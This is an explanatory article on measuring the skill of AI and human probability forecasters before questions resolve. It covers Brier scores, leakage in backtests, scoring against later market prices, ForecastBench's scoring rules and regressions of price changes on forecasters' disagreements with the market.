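# Judging AI Forecasters Before Their Questions Resolve

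## Why forecasting skill is hard to measure while questions are open

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that states how likely the forecaster thinks an event is. Weather services issue these forecasts daily, and volunteers submit them on platforms such as Metaculus for questions about politics, economics and technology. Traders on prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price serves as a forecast. Each question has written rules for deciding its answer. When the question resolves, the answer becomes known and anyone can score the forecasts. A forecast's horizon is the time between the forecast and the question's resolution.

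The usual way to find out who forecasts well is to wait until questions resolve and compare the forecasts with the outcomes. For a question about next month's interest rates, the wait is short. But many questions about AI, such as whether an AI system will cause a catastrophe before 2050 or what share of human work AI will do in 2040, will resolve too late to help people who want to know now whose forecasts deserve weight. This is why people are interested in early measures, which are measures of forecasting skill that can be computed before resolution.

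The forecasters being judged are both people and AI systems. The people include AI researchers, tournament participants and superforecasters, whom organisers selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments. The AI systems are mostly language models that search the web, read what they find and return a probability. Some now forecast about as well as a market. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight AI agents on 54 questions with a matching Polymarket contract and found six close to the market price in accuracy. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) found that every model trailed the market on a different set of 144 questions.

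### Scoring a probability

The standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in a meteorological journal in 1950. It is the squared difference between the probability *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 70% chance to an interest-rate rise scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the rise comes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, which is a useful baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing. Some studies, including *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), double the score, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

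The Brier score is a proper scoring rule: forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose someone believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*. The expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster has no control over the last term, and the term before it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. If the forecaster believes 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, reporting 90% gives 0.25, and reporting 100% gives 0.30. Simpler measures don't favor honest reports in this way. Counting how often a forecast falls on the right side of 50% gives the same credit to 51% as to 99%, so exaggerating doesn't worsen the score.

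A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. Calibration is desirable, but a forecaster can achieve it while knowing very little. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals. Giving every cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. A forecast that gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, looks worse calibrated because 20% of them won, but it is more useful. Similarly, *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues) compared four AI agents and found that the least accurate was the best calibrated.

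The uninformative forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Atanasov and Himmelstein measured discrimination and calibration in data from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that ran large geopolitical forecasting tournaments in the 2010s. Overall accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with discrimination and 0.51 with calibration.

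The Brier score, where lower is better, also barely penalizes large relative errors about very unlikely events, which questions about AI risk often concern. If the true chance of an event is 0.3%, a forecaster who says 3% is wrong by a factor of ten, but the error adds only about 0.0007 to their expected score. That is negligible in an average over ordinary questions. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who foresees every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin flips averages 0.125. A forecaster with no special insight into the rare events but modest skill on the coin flips, scoring 0.15 there instead of 0.25, does better, averaging about 0.10.

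### Outcomes are slow and noisy

A single outcome provides little evidence of forecasting skill, even with a well-designed score. Each question yields one yes or no, as *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) points out, so telling a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one takes many questions. Suppose the true chance is 70% every time. The 60% forecaster still has a 30% chance of getting the better score on any one question. Under the Brier score, the 70% forecaster gains 0.07 relative to the other when the event happens and loses 0.13 when it doesn't, for an average lead of 0.01. It takes roughly 340 independent questions for the expected lead to reach twice its standard error.

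*Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), by FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, reports that the company's own system led the best rival by 0.010 in one comparison, with a margin of about 0.003 either way after 1,810 shared questions. Halving that margin would take four times as many questions. A live tournament supplies a few hundred questions per season, and the company says almost any two competent systems are tied on a few dozen.

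The questions are also not independent. The 2024 US presidential election, for example, influenced many political and economic questions about 2025. In September 2024, a careful forecaster would have averaged over both results, but one who assumed a particular winner would have had a roughly even chance of an excellent score, and so a better chance of finishing first. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true beliefs, but doing so doesn't necessarily give them the best chance of ranking first. Paleka and colleagues warn that the forecasters at the top of a leaderboard may be there because they were overconfident and happened to be right.

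Outcomes do reveal skill, given enough time and people. The Good Judgment Project started with thousands of forecasters, posed over 100 questions a season, waited about nine months and named the top 2% superforecasters. To test how stable accuracy was, Atanasov and Himmelstein randomly split the questions each of 515 project forecasters had answered into two halves and correlated accuracy between the halves. They scored each forecaster relative to peers on the same question, so that nobody gained by choosing easy ones. The correlation was 0.74, with only about 21 questions per half.

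Such a high figure from so few questions suggests that skill varied widely in the pool, so weak forecasters stood out quickly. Telling good forecasters from very good ones is harder, as described above. Diligence may also explain part of the stability. Accuracy was more stable for people's last forecasts before resolution (0.83) than for their first (0.68), and the chapter suggests that updating habits may explain the gap.

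Other data sets show lower correlations. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a later US government tournament, the split-sample correlation was 0.36 among 326 volunteers and 0.54 among 547 people recruited through an online labour market. From one season of the Good Judgment Project to the next, leaderboard ranks correlated at 0.37 and 0.44. The correlations for earnings in the project's prediction markets were lower, at 0.25 and 0.18.

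These correlations limit how strongly any early measure can correlate with later accuracy. If accuracy on half the questions has a reliability of 0.74, even a perfect measure of skill would correlate with it at only √0.74, or about 0.86. At a reliability of 0.36, the ceiling is 0.60. The correlations also come from short-term questions, as the median Good Judgment question stayed open for 81 days. Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts covered longer spans. In that study, calibration on short-term questions correlated with calibration on long-term ones at 0.53, and discrimination at 0.44, so skill carried over only in part.

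### Backtesting and its leaks

AI systems can be scored sooner with a backtest, in which the evaluator picks a past date, asks the system about events that have since resolved, and allows it only information from before that date. This works poorly with people because they remember what happened. A language model has only the information in its training data and what its search tool returns, so in principle the evaluator can restrict it to what was available at the time. The evaluator doesn't have to wait for the questions to resolve, and can repeat the test with a single component changed. FutureSearch gets 1,907 graded answers within hours this way, for about $2,000.

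All of this depends on keeping later information out, which ordinary search engines fail to do, even with date filters. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for pages dated before each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the opening date, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

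Later information leaks into older sources in several ways. A missile-tracking database first published in 2017 included launches through 2023. The text of a 2016 article contained no later information, but its sidebar linked to news of a December 2023 missile test that settled the question. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Omissions can also reveal an answer. If a timeline of US–Iranian conflict runs to 2025 and lists no war, it reveals that there was no war by 2024.

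Leaked answers improve scores substantially. On 93 questions, each with at least one page that gave away the answer, a model reading only clean pages scored 0.242, barely better than a constant 50%. With the strongly leaking pages, its score improved to 0.108. Tao and colleagues confirmed the problem by recording what commercial search services returned while questions were open, then rerunning the same searches with date filters after the questions resolved. The filtered results virtually stated the outcome for 43% to 92% of the questions, depending on the service. One model scored 0.224 on the recorded evidence, and 0.137 and 0.080 on the filtered results of two services. In a check in *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for engineering agents, a model that matched Polymarket on properly dated content appeared to beat it by 0.052 when a publication-date filter was the only safeguard.

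A question's presence in a backtest can also reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues compare this to a visitor from 2035 who asks whether humanity will find alien life before 2040. The visitor can already grade the reply, so the answer must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2040. Similarly, a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 can appear in a 2025 backtest only if the answer is no, since she would have turned 100 in 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of one well-known question set, and at least 10% of another, allowed this kind of deduction. The remedy is to keep only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by the time of the test.

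Questions written from news reports after the event create another problem, because these reports tend to cover things that happened. One such set included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Wang and colleagues report that in another set, over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer in their wording before they were edited.

### Frozen copies of the web

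The most thorough solution is to save web pages before the answer exists. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) gives each question a stored collection of tens of thousands of pages, and agents can research only from that collection. FutureSearch, which runs the third edition, Bench to the Future 3, reports that it has 2,386 questions posed as of late April or May 2026. When an agent searches, the system sends the query to a live search engine, discards any page it has no stored copy of, and writes new summaries from the stored text.

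Stored pages cannot change, but if today's search engine ranks them, pages that later events made prominent can rise to the top. Wang and colleagues avoid this by ranking documents in their own archive with word statistics from before the cutoff, while Tao and colleagues store the search results.

Leaks through training data are harder to prevent. Liptay and colleagues had to exclude Claude Opus 4.7 from the second edition because it showed knowledge of the outcomes. Claude Opus 5, tested in the third edition, has a training cutoff of May 2026, the same month as some of the questions. FutureSearch asked it about five events from that month, such as who won the Kentucky Derby, and it got none right. Its lead over other models was also no larger on questions close to its training period. The company found no leaked outcomes but could not rule out that more recent knowledge of the news helped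 the model direct its research.

According to the 2025 paper, frozen-web results are comparable to live ones. That evidence comes from a company whose system ranks first on the leaderboard, and the company treats outside tournaments as the authoritative test.

Better storage doesn't remove the time limit on backtests. A backtest question must resolve after the model's training ends and before the test takes place, which usually leaves a window of months. The second edition's questions opened in October 2025 and had all resolved by the end of December. Even within a window that short, results can depend on how far ahead the model forecasts. FutureSearch ran one model in two software frameworks and found them tied on questions 30 days ahead, but at 60 days one had worsened to 0.154 while the other stayed near 0.144.

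A backtest cannot measure skill at forecasting events without precedent. If no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of a given size, every past question about one resolves to no, and a program that always answers 0% gets a perfect score. A forecast of 2% scores worse than the program's, and it gets the same score whether it was well reasoned or careless.

### What to ask of an early measure

An early measure is useful if it predicts accuracy on other questions, is hard to fake, and keeps working on the kind of question one cares about.

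A measure of skill should be tested against accuracy on other questions, because luck on the same questions affects both the measure and the accuracy score. In the Good Judgment data, calibration correlated at 0.51 with accuracy on the same questions and at 0.36 with accuracy on the other half. The 0.36 figure is the one that should be compared with the 0.74 for past accuracy.

A measure is hard to fake if forecasters who know about it cannot improve their score without forecasting better. Correlations among people who were not trying to game the measure provide little evidence of whether it is hard to fake. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite evidence that forecasters who write longer explanations are slightly more accurate, with correlations of 0.12 to 0.22, but a language model told to write at length can easily do so without forecasting better.

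It is hardest to establish whether a measure of forecasting skill still works at long horizons. All evidence that a measure taken before questions resolve tracks accuracy comes from questions that have since resolved, most of them within a year. Forecasters with strong short-run records still disagree widely about long-run AI risk. For a question about 2050, the case for a measure depends mainly on whether its underlying assumption, such as that a crowd's errors cancel out, is as believable over decades as over three months.

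## Scoring a forecast against a later consensus

Sports bettors have an early measure of skill called closing-line value. A bookmaker's odds on a match change as bets come in and news about injuries spreads, and the final odds before the match begins are called the closing line. Closing-line value is how much better a bettor's odds were than the closing line, and the bettor can compute it before the match is decided. The same idea works for probability forecasts. An evaluator can record a forecast, wait a few weeks, and check whether the consensus has moved toward it.

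### Closing-line value in sports betting

Decimal odds are the total payout per dollar staked, so a winning $1 bet at 2.50 pays $2.50. A bettor breaks even at those odds by winning 40% of the time, since 1/2.50 = 0.40.

Before comparing odds, the bettor has to remove the bookmaker's margin. Suppose a tennis match closes at 2.10 for one player and 1.75 for the other. These odds imply probabilities of 47.6% and 57.1%, which add up to 104.8%. The extra 4.8% is the margin. Dividing both probabilities by 1.048 gives 45.5% and 54.5%, and the fair odds for a 45.5% chance are 2.20. Someone who bet on the first player at 2.50 has a closing-line value of 2.50/2.20 − 1, or +13.6%. Using the raw closing odds of 2.10 would give +19.0%, which is too high.

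Dividing by the total is the simplest way to remove the margin, but it assumes the bookmaker takes the same share from both sides. Bookmakers often take more from bets on outsiders. When they do, the method overstates the outsider's chance, and so also overstates the closing-line value of people who bet on outsiders.

If the fair closing odds are right, closing-line value equals expected profit. A 45.5% chance of receiving $2.50 is worth about $1.136, so each dollar staked earns 13.6 cents on average. Skill takes much longer to detect from actual profits than from closing-line value. A bettor with a 2% advantage on roughly even-money bets needs about 10,000 of them before the expected profit reaches twice its standard error.

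But beating the closing line predicts profit only if the line moves toward the truth. If fans of a popular team bet heavily on it just before kickoff and push its odds too low, everyone who backed the team earlier has positive closing-line value but no real advantage.

Prediction markets provide some evidence that later prices are more accurate. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of an AI forecasting benchmark, compared market prices ten days apart on 3,175 resolved questions. The Brier score improved from 0.0843 for the earlier prices to 0.0767 for the later ones.

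### The same comparison with probabilities

Let *q* be the market price when the forecaster gives probability *p*, let *c* be the price at some later date, and let *y* be the outcome, 1 or 0. Once the question resolves, the forecaster's gain over the market is the difference between the two Brier scores:

(*q* − *y*)² − (*p* − *y*)²

While the question is still open, an evaluator can put the later price in place of the outcome:

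(*q* − *c*)² − (*p* − *c*)²

Expanding the squares turns the outcome version into (*q* − *p*)(*q* + *p* − 2*y*) and the price version into (*q* − *p*)(*q* + *p* − 2*c*). The price version therefore exceeds the outcome version by

2(*p* − *q*)(*c* − *y*)

Both *p* and *q* are fixed when the forecaster answers. The excess averages zero if *c* and *y* have the same expected value given everything known at that time. For example, if the event happens in 30% of the situations that looked identical when the forecaster answered, the later price would have to average 30% across those situations. When the later price is calibrated in this sense, both versions have the same expected value, so the evaluator can estimate the forecaster's gain without knowing any outcomes.

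The later price can be far from the truth on some questions, because random errors cancel out over many questions as long as they are unrelated to what was known earlier. The opening price, *q*, is also optional, and replacing it with a second forecaster's probability compares the two forecasters directly.

The result applies only to differences between forecasts. A forecast's squared distance from the later price is usually smaller than its eventual Brier score, because the distance leaves out the uncertainty that remains at the later date. For a calibrated price *c*, the omitted part averages *c*(1 − *c*). If the later price is 50%, a forecast of 50% has a distance of zero, but its Brier score will be 0.25 whatever the outcome. Distances from prices can therefore rank forecasters who answered the same questions, but an evaluator shouldn't average them with outcome scores from other questions.

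### How many questions this saves

Suppose the market price is 0.40, the forecaster says 0.50, and the later price averages 0.48. The expected gain is (0.40 − 0.48)² − (0.50 − 0.48)² = 0.0064 − 0.0004 = 0.006.

Detecting such a small gain from outcomes takes many questions. The forecaster beats the market by 0.11 if the event happens and loses by 0.09 if it doesn't. The gain on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.1, roughly 17 times the average gain, so it takes about 1,100 independent questions for the expected gain to reach twice its standard error.

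Prices vary much less than outcomes. If the later price has a standard deviation of 0.05, the measured gain has a standard deviation of only 0.01, and about 11 questions are enough. The saving shrinks as the later price becomes more variable:

| Scored against | Standard deviation | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Later price | 0.05 | about 11 |
| Later price | 0.10 | about 44 |
| Later price | 0.20 | about 180 |
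| Outcome | 0.50 | about 1,100 |

The data from Dominus suggest that a standard deviation of 0.05 is optimistic even for a short wait. If the later prices were calibrated, the 0.0076 improvement in Brier score equals the average squared price change, so prices typically moved about nine percentage points in ten days. With a standard deviation of that size, the example would need about 34 questions, still far fewer than 1,100.

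Separating skill from luck can take many resolved questions. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, compared a search-based AI forecaster with market prices on 200 resolved questions. The forecaster, which could see the market price, had a better Brier score by about 0.008, but 200 outcomes were too few to rule out luck.

All these figures assume that the questions are independent, but prices on related questions move together, as their outcomes do. If one surprising model release shifts the prices of forty AI questions in a day, the forty gains may provide little more evidence of skill than one.

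### Choosing the later price

The last price before a match is a natural reference point for a sports bet, because most betting on the winner takes place before the match and most information about the winner arrives during it. A prediction market has no such point, because trading continues while the event unfolds. Its last price is usually close to 0 or 1, so scoring a forecast against that price takes as long as scoring it against the outcome and is almost as noisy. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes a related problem with late forecasts in Prophet Arena, a benchmark that uses market prices as a moving baseline. The benchmark excludes forecasts from the last three hours before resolution, when access to live information matters more than reasoning.

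The evaluator therefore has to choose how long to wait before scoring. Traders need time to find and act on the information behind a good forecast. Suppose the true chance in the example is 0.48, but after a week the price has risen only from 0.40 to 0.44. The forecast of 0.50 is further from the new price than the old price was, so its measured gain is −0.002, even though it was closer to the true chance. A longer wait gives the price more time to adjust, but it also allows more unrelated news to move the price. Evaluators should fix the interval before they see any prices, since otherwise they could pick the date that favors a preferred forecaster.

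With no interval, the measure can't detect that a forecaster is better than the market. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) scored four language models on open Polymarket questions by their squared distance from the price at the same time. Here *c* equals *q*, so repeating the price gets the best possible score and every disagreement counts as an error. In the study, models with better recall of similar past events were more accurate on resolved questions and closer to the price on open ones. This suggests that distance from the current price can identify poorly informed models.

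The opening price should also reflect the same information as the forecast. If the evaluator uses a ten-day-old price as *q*, a forecaster who reads today's news gets credit for anticipating changes that have already happened. In the data from Dominus, replacing the ten-day-old price with the current one improved the Brier score by 0.0076. A program that only looked up the current price would show that gain, which is larger than the 0.006 in the example.

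The reverse problem arises with language models that have no search tool, because traders have seen news that the models have not. Douven (2026) dealt with this in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* by using the market price from each model's training cutoff, the date when its training data end. The models were still substantially less accurate than the market, so the traders' newer information did not explain the whole gap.

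Finally, the evaluator must decide which markets have enough trading for their prices to be useful. Douven required at least 75 traders per question on Manifold, a platform where people bet with play money, which left 254 questions. Kalshi, Polymarket and Metaculus did not have enough suitable questions in the period the study needed. Stricter filters give more trustworthy prices but leave fewer questions, and only those that attract traders.

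A heavily traded question can still be uninformative. About half the market questions that Dominus examined had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 1. Most of those prices had little room to move, so they are little help in identifying who anticipated a change.

### How ForecastBench scores open questions

ForecastBench, a public benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, once used later consensus forecasts to score open questions. In the original design, described in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), AI systems received 1,000 questions every two weeks and had 24 hours to answer them. In occasional surveys, superforecasters and members of the public answered 200 questions from the same set.

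Some questions came from prediction markets and forecasting platforms: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The system used templates to generate the others from public datasets. One of these was whether the number of protests in Niger would rise by at least 10%. For the dataset questions, forecasters gave separate probabilities for up to eight dates, from seven days to ten years ahead.

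Dataset questions received a score only when their dates arrived. Market questions received a provisional score every night, equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the platform's crowd forecast from the day before. When a question resolved, its Brier score replaced the provisional one. Karger and colleagues justified this rule by pointing out that crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as resolution nears.

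The justification is weakest just after forecasters answer, when the crowd has had little time to learn anything new. A system that agreed with the crowd scored well at first, whether or not the crowd was right. If a system skipped a market question, the organizers filled in the crowd forecast from the day answers were due, so the question started with a nearly perfect provisional score. Karger and colleagues acknowledged that some people might find this too generous, but they didn't want systems to gain an advantage by collecting prices from the platforms' websites.

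The original leaderboard also averaged provisional scores with final ones. This was fair while everyone answered the same questions. But if two systems were tested months apart, the averaging would favor the newer one, because more of its questions would still be open and provisional scores leave out the remaining uncertainty.

In October 2025, the institute changed its ranking method to compare forecasters who had answered different questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe the new difficulty-adjusted Brier score in *How well can large language models predict the future?*. For market questions on the main leaderboard, this score is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's, so nobody gains by receiving easy questions. Murphy found that question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in performance on a sample of ForecastBench questions.

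The market price in this adjustment comes from the day forecasts are due. The adjusted score therefore measures how much a forecaster improved on that price, as judged by the outcome, so the evaluator can't compute it until the question resolves. Dominus reproduced the superforecasters' published market score in August 2026 using only their 57 resolved market questions, so ForecastBench appears to have stopped counting open market questions. New systems now wait 50 days before joining the main leaderboard, because Bastani and colleagues found that reliable estimates take about that long.

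Each round now has 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions, weighted equally in the overall score. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from Cassi AI was the first to rank above superforecasters on market questions. The institute considered its results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. Its superforecaster predictions were two years old, so the comparison relied on statistical extrapolation.

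Scoring forecasts against outcomes avoids rewarding agreement with a mistaken crowd, but it limits what the benchmark can measure. One market question from September 2025 asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Forecasts on it would have received a provisional score almost immediately under the original rule, but now they may go unscored for years. In April 2026, *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, pointed out that only a fraction of the questions had resolved, mostly dataset questions with the shortest horizons.

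### Biased prices

Dominus tested 527 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench against the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Most forecasters would therefore be more accurate if they moved closer to the price.

The market price can still be wrong in ways that matter. On the 57 resolved questions that superforecasters had answered, their average score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003. A difference of that size would be fairly unlikely to arise by luck in a single test chosen in advance, but luck could explain it among 527 tests.

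*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from a larger sample that market prices leave out useful information. The paper tests an AI system built at the investment firm Bridgewater on 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets. The system was less accurate than the market, but a combination of its forecasts and the market price was more accurate than the price alone. Scoring the system against a later price credits it for the missing information only if traders have picked that information up by then; if they never do, some of the system's best forecasts will be counted as mistakes.

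A small bias in the later price can make a forecaster appear to beat the opening price when it has no real advantage. In the earlier example, the price rose from 0.40 to an average of 0.48, and the forecaster who said 0.50 gained 0.006. Suppose the later price is three percentage points too high and the event happens 45% of the time. Forecasts of 0.40 and 0.50 are then equally far from 0.45, but the measured gain is still 0.006. Adding more questions with the same bias only makes the false result look more certain.

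Market bias distorts a forecaster's score less when it is unrelated to the forecaster's disagreements with the market. If prices are always three points too high, but the forecaster is above the market as often as below it and by similar amounts, the errors cancel. They don't cancel when forecasters and traders share a tendency, such as overestimating dramatic events. Traders also have less reason to correct a bias on distant questions, because their money would be tied up for years.

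### Thin markets and forecasters who move prices

In a thin market, where few people trade, the price may stay the same for weeks because nobody has looked at the question. A forecaster who disagrees with that price loses points even if the forecast is much better. With a price stuck at 0.40, a forecast of 0.50 has a measured gain of −0.01.

A careless trade can cause the opposite error. If it pushes the price from 0.48 to 0.40 just before the evaluator records it, anyone who forecasts 0.48 appears to anticipate the recovery. The forecast is better than the recorded price, but beating a price that one person moved by accident requires little skill. Averaging prices over several days reduces the effect of such trades.

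Forecasters can also move the price. Suppose the market price of 0.40 is correct, but an AI system forecasts 0.50 and its owner buys contracts until the price reaches 0.46. The later price is closer to the system's forecast than to the original price, so the measured gain is +0.002. The system is worse than the market by 0.01 when judged by outcomes. The owner loses money on average by buying at prices that are too high, but in a thin market the loss may be small compared with the value of a good ranking.

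This can happen even if the owner doesn't intend any manipulation. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reports meeting the founder of a forecasting company who said the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. A system that trades on this scale can affect the prices evaluators use to judge it. Other traders may also follow its forecasts, or use AI systems built on the same language models and so make the same mistakes.

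When a platform averages people's forecasts, the consensus includes the forecast being evaluated, so that forecast is partly scored against itself. In a plain average of ten forecasts, raising one by ten percentage points raises the consensus by one point. The evaluator can remove that forecast and recalculate the average, but has no comparable way to remove one trader's influence from a market price.

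Keeping forecasts secret until the evaluator has recorded the later price prevents other traders from following them, though it doesn't stop the forecasters' owners from trading. ForecastBench's organizers publish each set of forecasts one day after submission, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. Publication can't affect the outcomes of most questions, so it does little harm to the current scoring method. Under the original method, traders who read the published forecasts could have moved the crowd forecast toward them and improved the provisional scores.

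## Testing whether a forecaster anticipates market movement

A forecaster can be less accurate than the market price and still know something that traders don't. Suppose someone learns early that a product launch is likely to slip. They correctly think the market price for an on-time launch is too high, but they overreact and forecast a far lower probability than the evidence supports. The forecast scores badly when judged by its squared distance from a later price. An evaluator can still detect the forecaster's information by checking whether prices tend to move toward their forecasts after the two disagree.

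### Regressing price changes on disagreements

As before, *q* is the market price when the forecaster answers, *p* is the forecast and *c* is the later price. The forecaster's disagreement with the market is *p* − *q*, and the later price change is *c* − *q*. Using many questions, the evaluator fits the line

*c* − *q* = *a* + *b*(*p* − *q*) + error

The slope *b* measures how far the market price later moves toward the forecast, on average, as a fraction of the initial gap between them. With a slope of 1, a forecast ten percentage points above the price is followed by an average rise of ten points. A slope of 0 means the gap carries no information about where the price is heading. A slope above 1 means the forecaster tends to pick the right direction but underestimate how far the price will move. A negative slope means the price tends to move away from the forecast.

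The intercept *a* captures movement that all the questions share. In a quiet month, prices on questions about dramatic events may all drift down. Without an intercept, someone who always forecasts below the price would get credit for the drift.

The slope also determines whether the forecaster beats the opening price. The gain in squared distance, (*q* − *c*)² − (*p* − *c*)², expands to

2(*p* − *q*)(*c* − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)²

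If the intercept is zero, the price change averages *b*(*p* − *q*), so the expected gain is

(*p* − *q*)²(2*b* − 1)

This is positive only if *b* exceeds 0.5. A forecaster with a slope between 0 and 0.5 has information that the market lacks, but scores worse than someone who repeats the price because its forecasts tend to be on the right side of the price but overshoot by too much.

Such a forecaster is still useful to anyone who can see the price. Moving only a fraction *w* of the way from the price to the forecast changes the expected gain to (*p* − *q*)²(2*wb* − *w*²), which is largest when *w* equals *b*. The best mix therefore gains *b*²(*p* − *q*)². For a price of 0.40 and a forecast of 0.50, the results are:

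| Slope | Average later price | Gain from the forecast | Gain from the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | +0.0100 | +0.0100 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | +0.0060 | +0.0064 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 | +0.0025 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | −0.0040 | +0.0009 |
| 0 | 0.40 | −0.0100 | 0 |

A low slope doesn't always mean the forecaster overreacted. It can also mean that traders have not caught up yet.

The slope *b* can be estimated more precisely when the forecaster disagrees with the market by larger amounts. If disagreements and unrelated price movements both have a standard deviation of ten points, the standard error of *b* is 1/√*n*, or about 0.1 with 100 independent questions. Using outcomes instead of later prices would take about 2,500 questions for the same precision. Large disagreements dominate the estimate, since one 50-point disagreement has as much weight as 25 ten-point disagreements.

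A careless trade just before the evaluator records the opening price can also give an unskilled forecaster a positive slope, because *q* appears on both sides of the equation. On such questions, a program that repeats yesterday's price would get a slope near 1. The evaluator can reduce this problem by recording the opening price twice, a day apart, and measuring the disagreement from the first price and the price change from the second.

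### Adding the forecast to the price

The same regression works on resolved questions, with the outcome in place of the later price. The slope is then the forecast's weight in the mix of forecast and price that would have had the best Brier score. This version takes longer, but it doesn't depend on later prices being right.

Alur and colleagues ran this test on the AI system they built at Bridgewater. They found the best weights for the forecast and the price that added up to one, then scored the combined forecast on questions they had left out of the fit.

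| Questions | Price | AI system | Mix | Weight on AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610 from liquid markets | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.106 | 0.33 |
| 76 from ForecastBench | 0.097 | 0.075 | 0.079 | 0.87 |

On liquid markets, where there is plenty of trading, the mix beat both the price and the system. The weight of 0.33 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.47) is in the range where a forecaster has information but scores worse than the price. Under the formulas above, a score gap of 0.015 and a slope of 0.33 imply a typical disagreement of about 21 points and predict that the best mix will gain 0.005 over the price, which matches the observed gain. The 1,610 questions came from 322 markets at five dates each, so they provide less evidence than 1,610 independent questions would.

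On the ForecastBench questions, the system scored better when its prompt included the market price (0.075) than when it didn't (0.085). The price appeared to add nothing to the forecasts in the test, probably because they already contained most of its information.

*Forecasting Future Language* (2026) found a similar benefit on narrower questions about whether particular words would come up in a company's earnings call. A combination of market prices and a language model's forecasts predicted the answers better than the prices alone.

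Most language models seem to add much less. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, analyzed 370,972 forecasts from 25 ForecastBench rounds. The group, which also develops forecasting systems, measured how much adding a forecast to the price raised the probability that a fitted model gave to the actual outcome. Even a useless variable improves a model's fit to the data used to fit it, so the group subtracted the improvement expected by chance. The remaining increase was about 0.1%, with no upward trend between 2024 and 2026. For superforecasters in the July 2024 round, it was nearly 10%.

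The superforecaster result comes from 23 people and 56 questions, and some of their advantage may have come from having more recent news. Their median forecast beat the market price by 0.044 in this study by Vaticinus Research, which appears to have used the price from ten days before forecasts were due. Dominus's analysis used the price on the due date and found an advantage of only 0.017 on nearly the same questions.

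Differences in research may explain the contrast with the Bridgewater system, which searches the news repeatedly and combines ten runs. Most of the models in the larger study had only basic prompts. Outside teams' systems, many of which used search tools, added somewhat more than the basic models, but their average fell to about zero without their best round.

Vaticinus Research also tested whether this kind of slope could rank individual forecasters. It randomly split each round's questions in half and ranked the models on each half. The two rankings correlated at only 0.22, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score. With a few hundred questions, an outcome-based slope is therefore better suited to judging a whole group of forecasters than to ranking its members. Slopes based on later prices should be more reliable because prices are less noisy than outcomes.

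A single slope may also hide differences between questions. *TimeSeek* (2026) found that AI agents' disagreements with the market were more informative when the price was near 50% than when traders were confident. Dominus found the same pattern on ForecastBench, where forecasters did best relative to the market on its most uncertain questions. An evaluator with enough data can estimate separate slopes for uncertain and nearly settled markets.

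### Copying the price

A forecaster who always repeats the market price never disagrees with it, so there is no slope to estimate. That forecaster can still rank near the top of an accuracy leaderboard.

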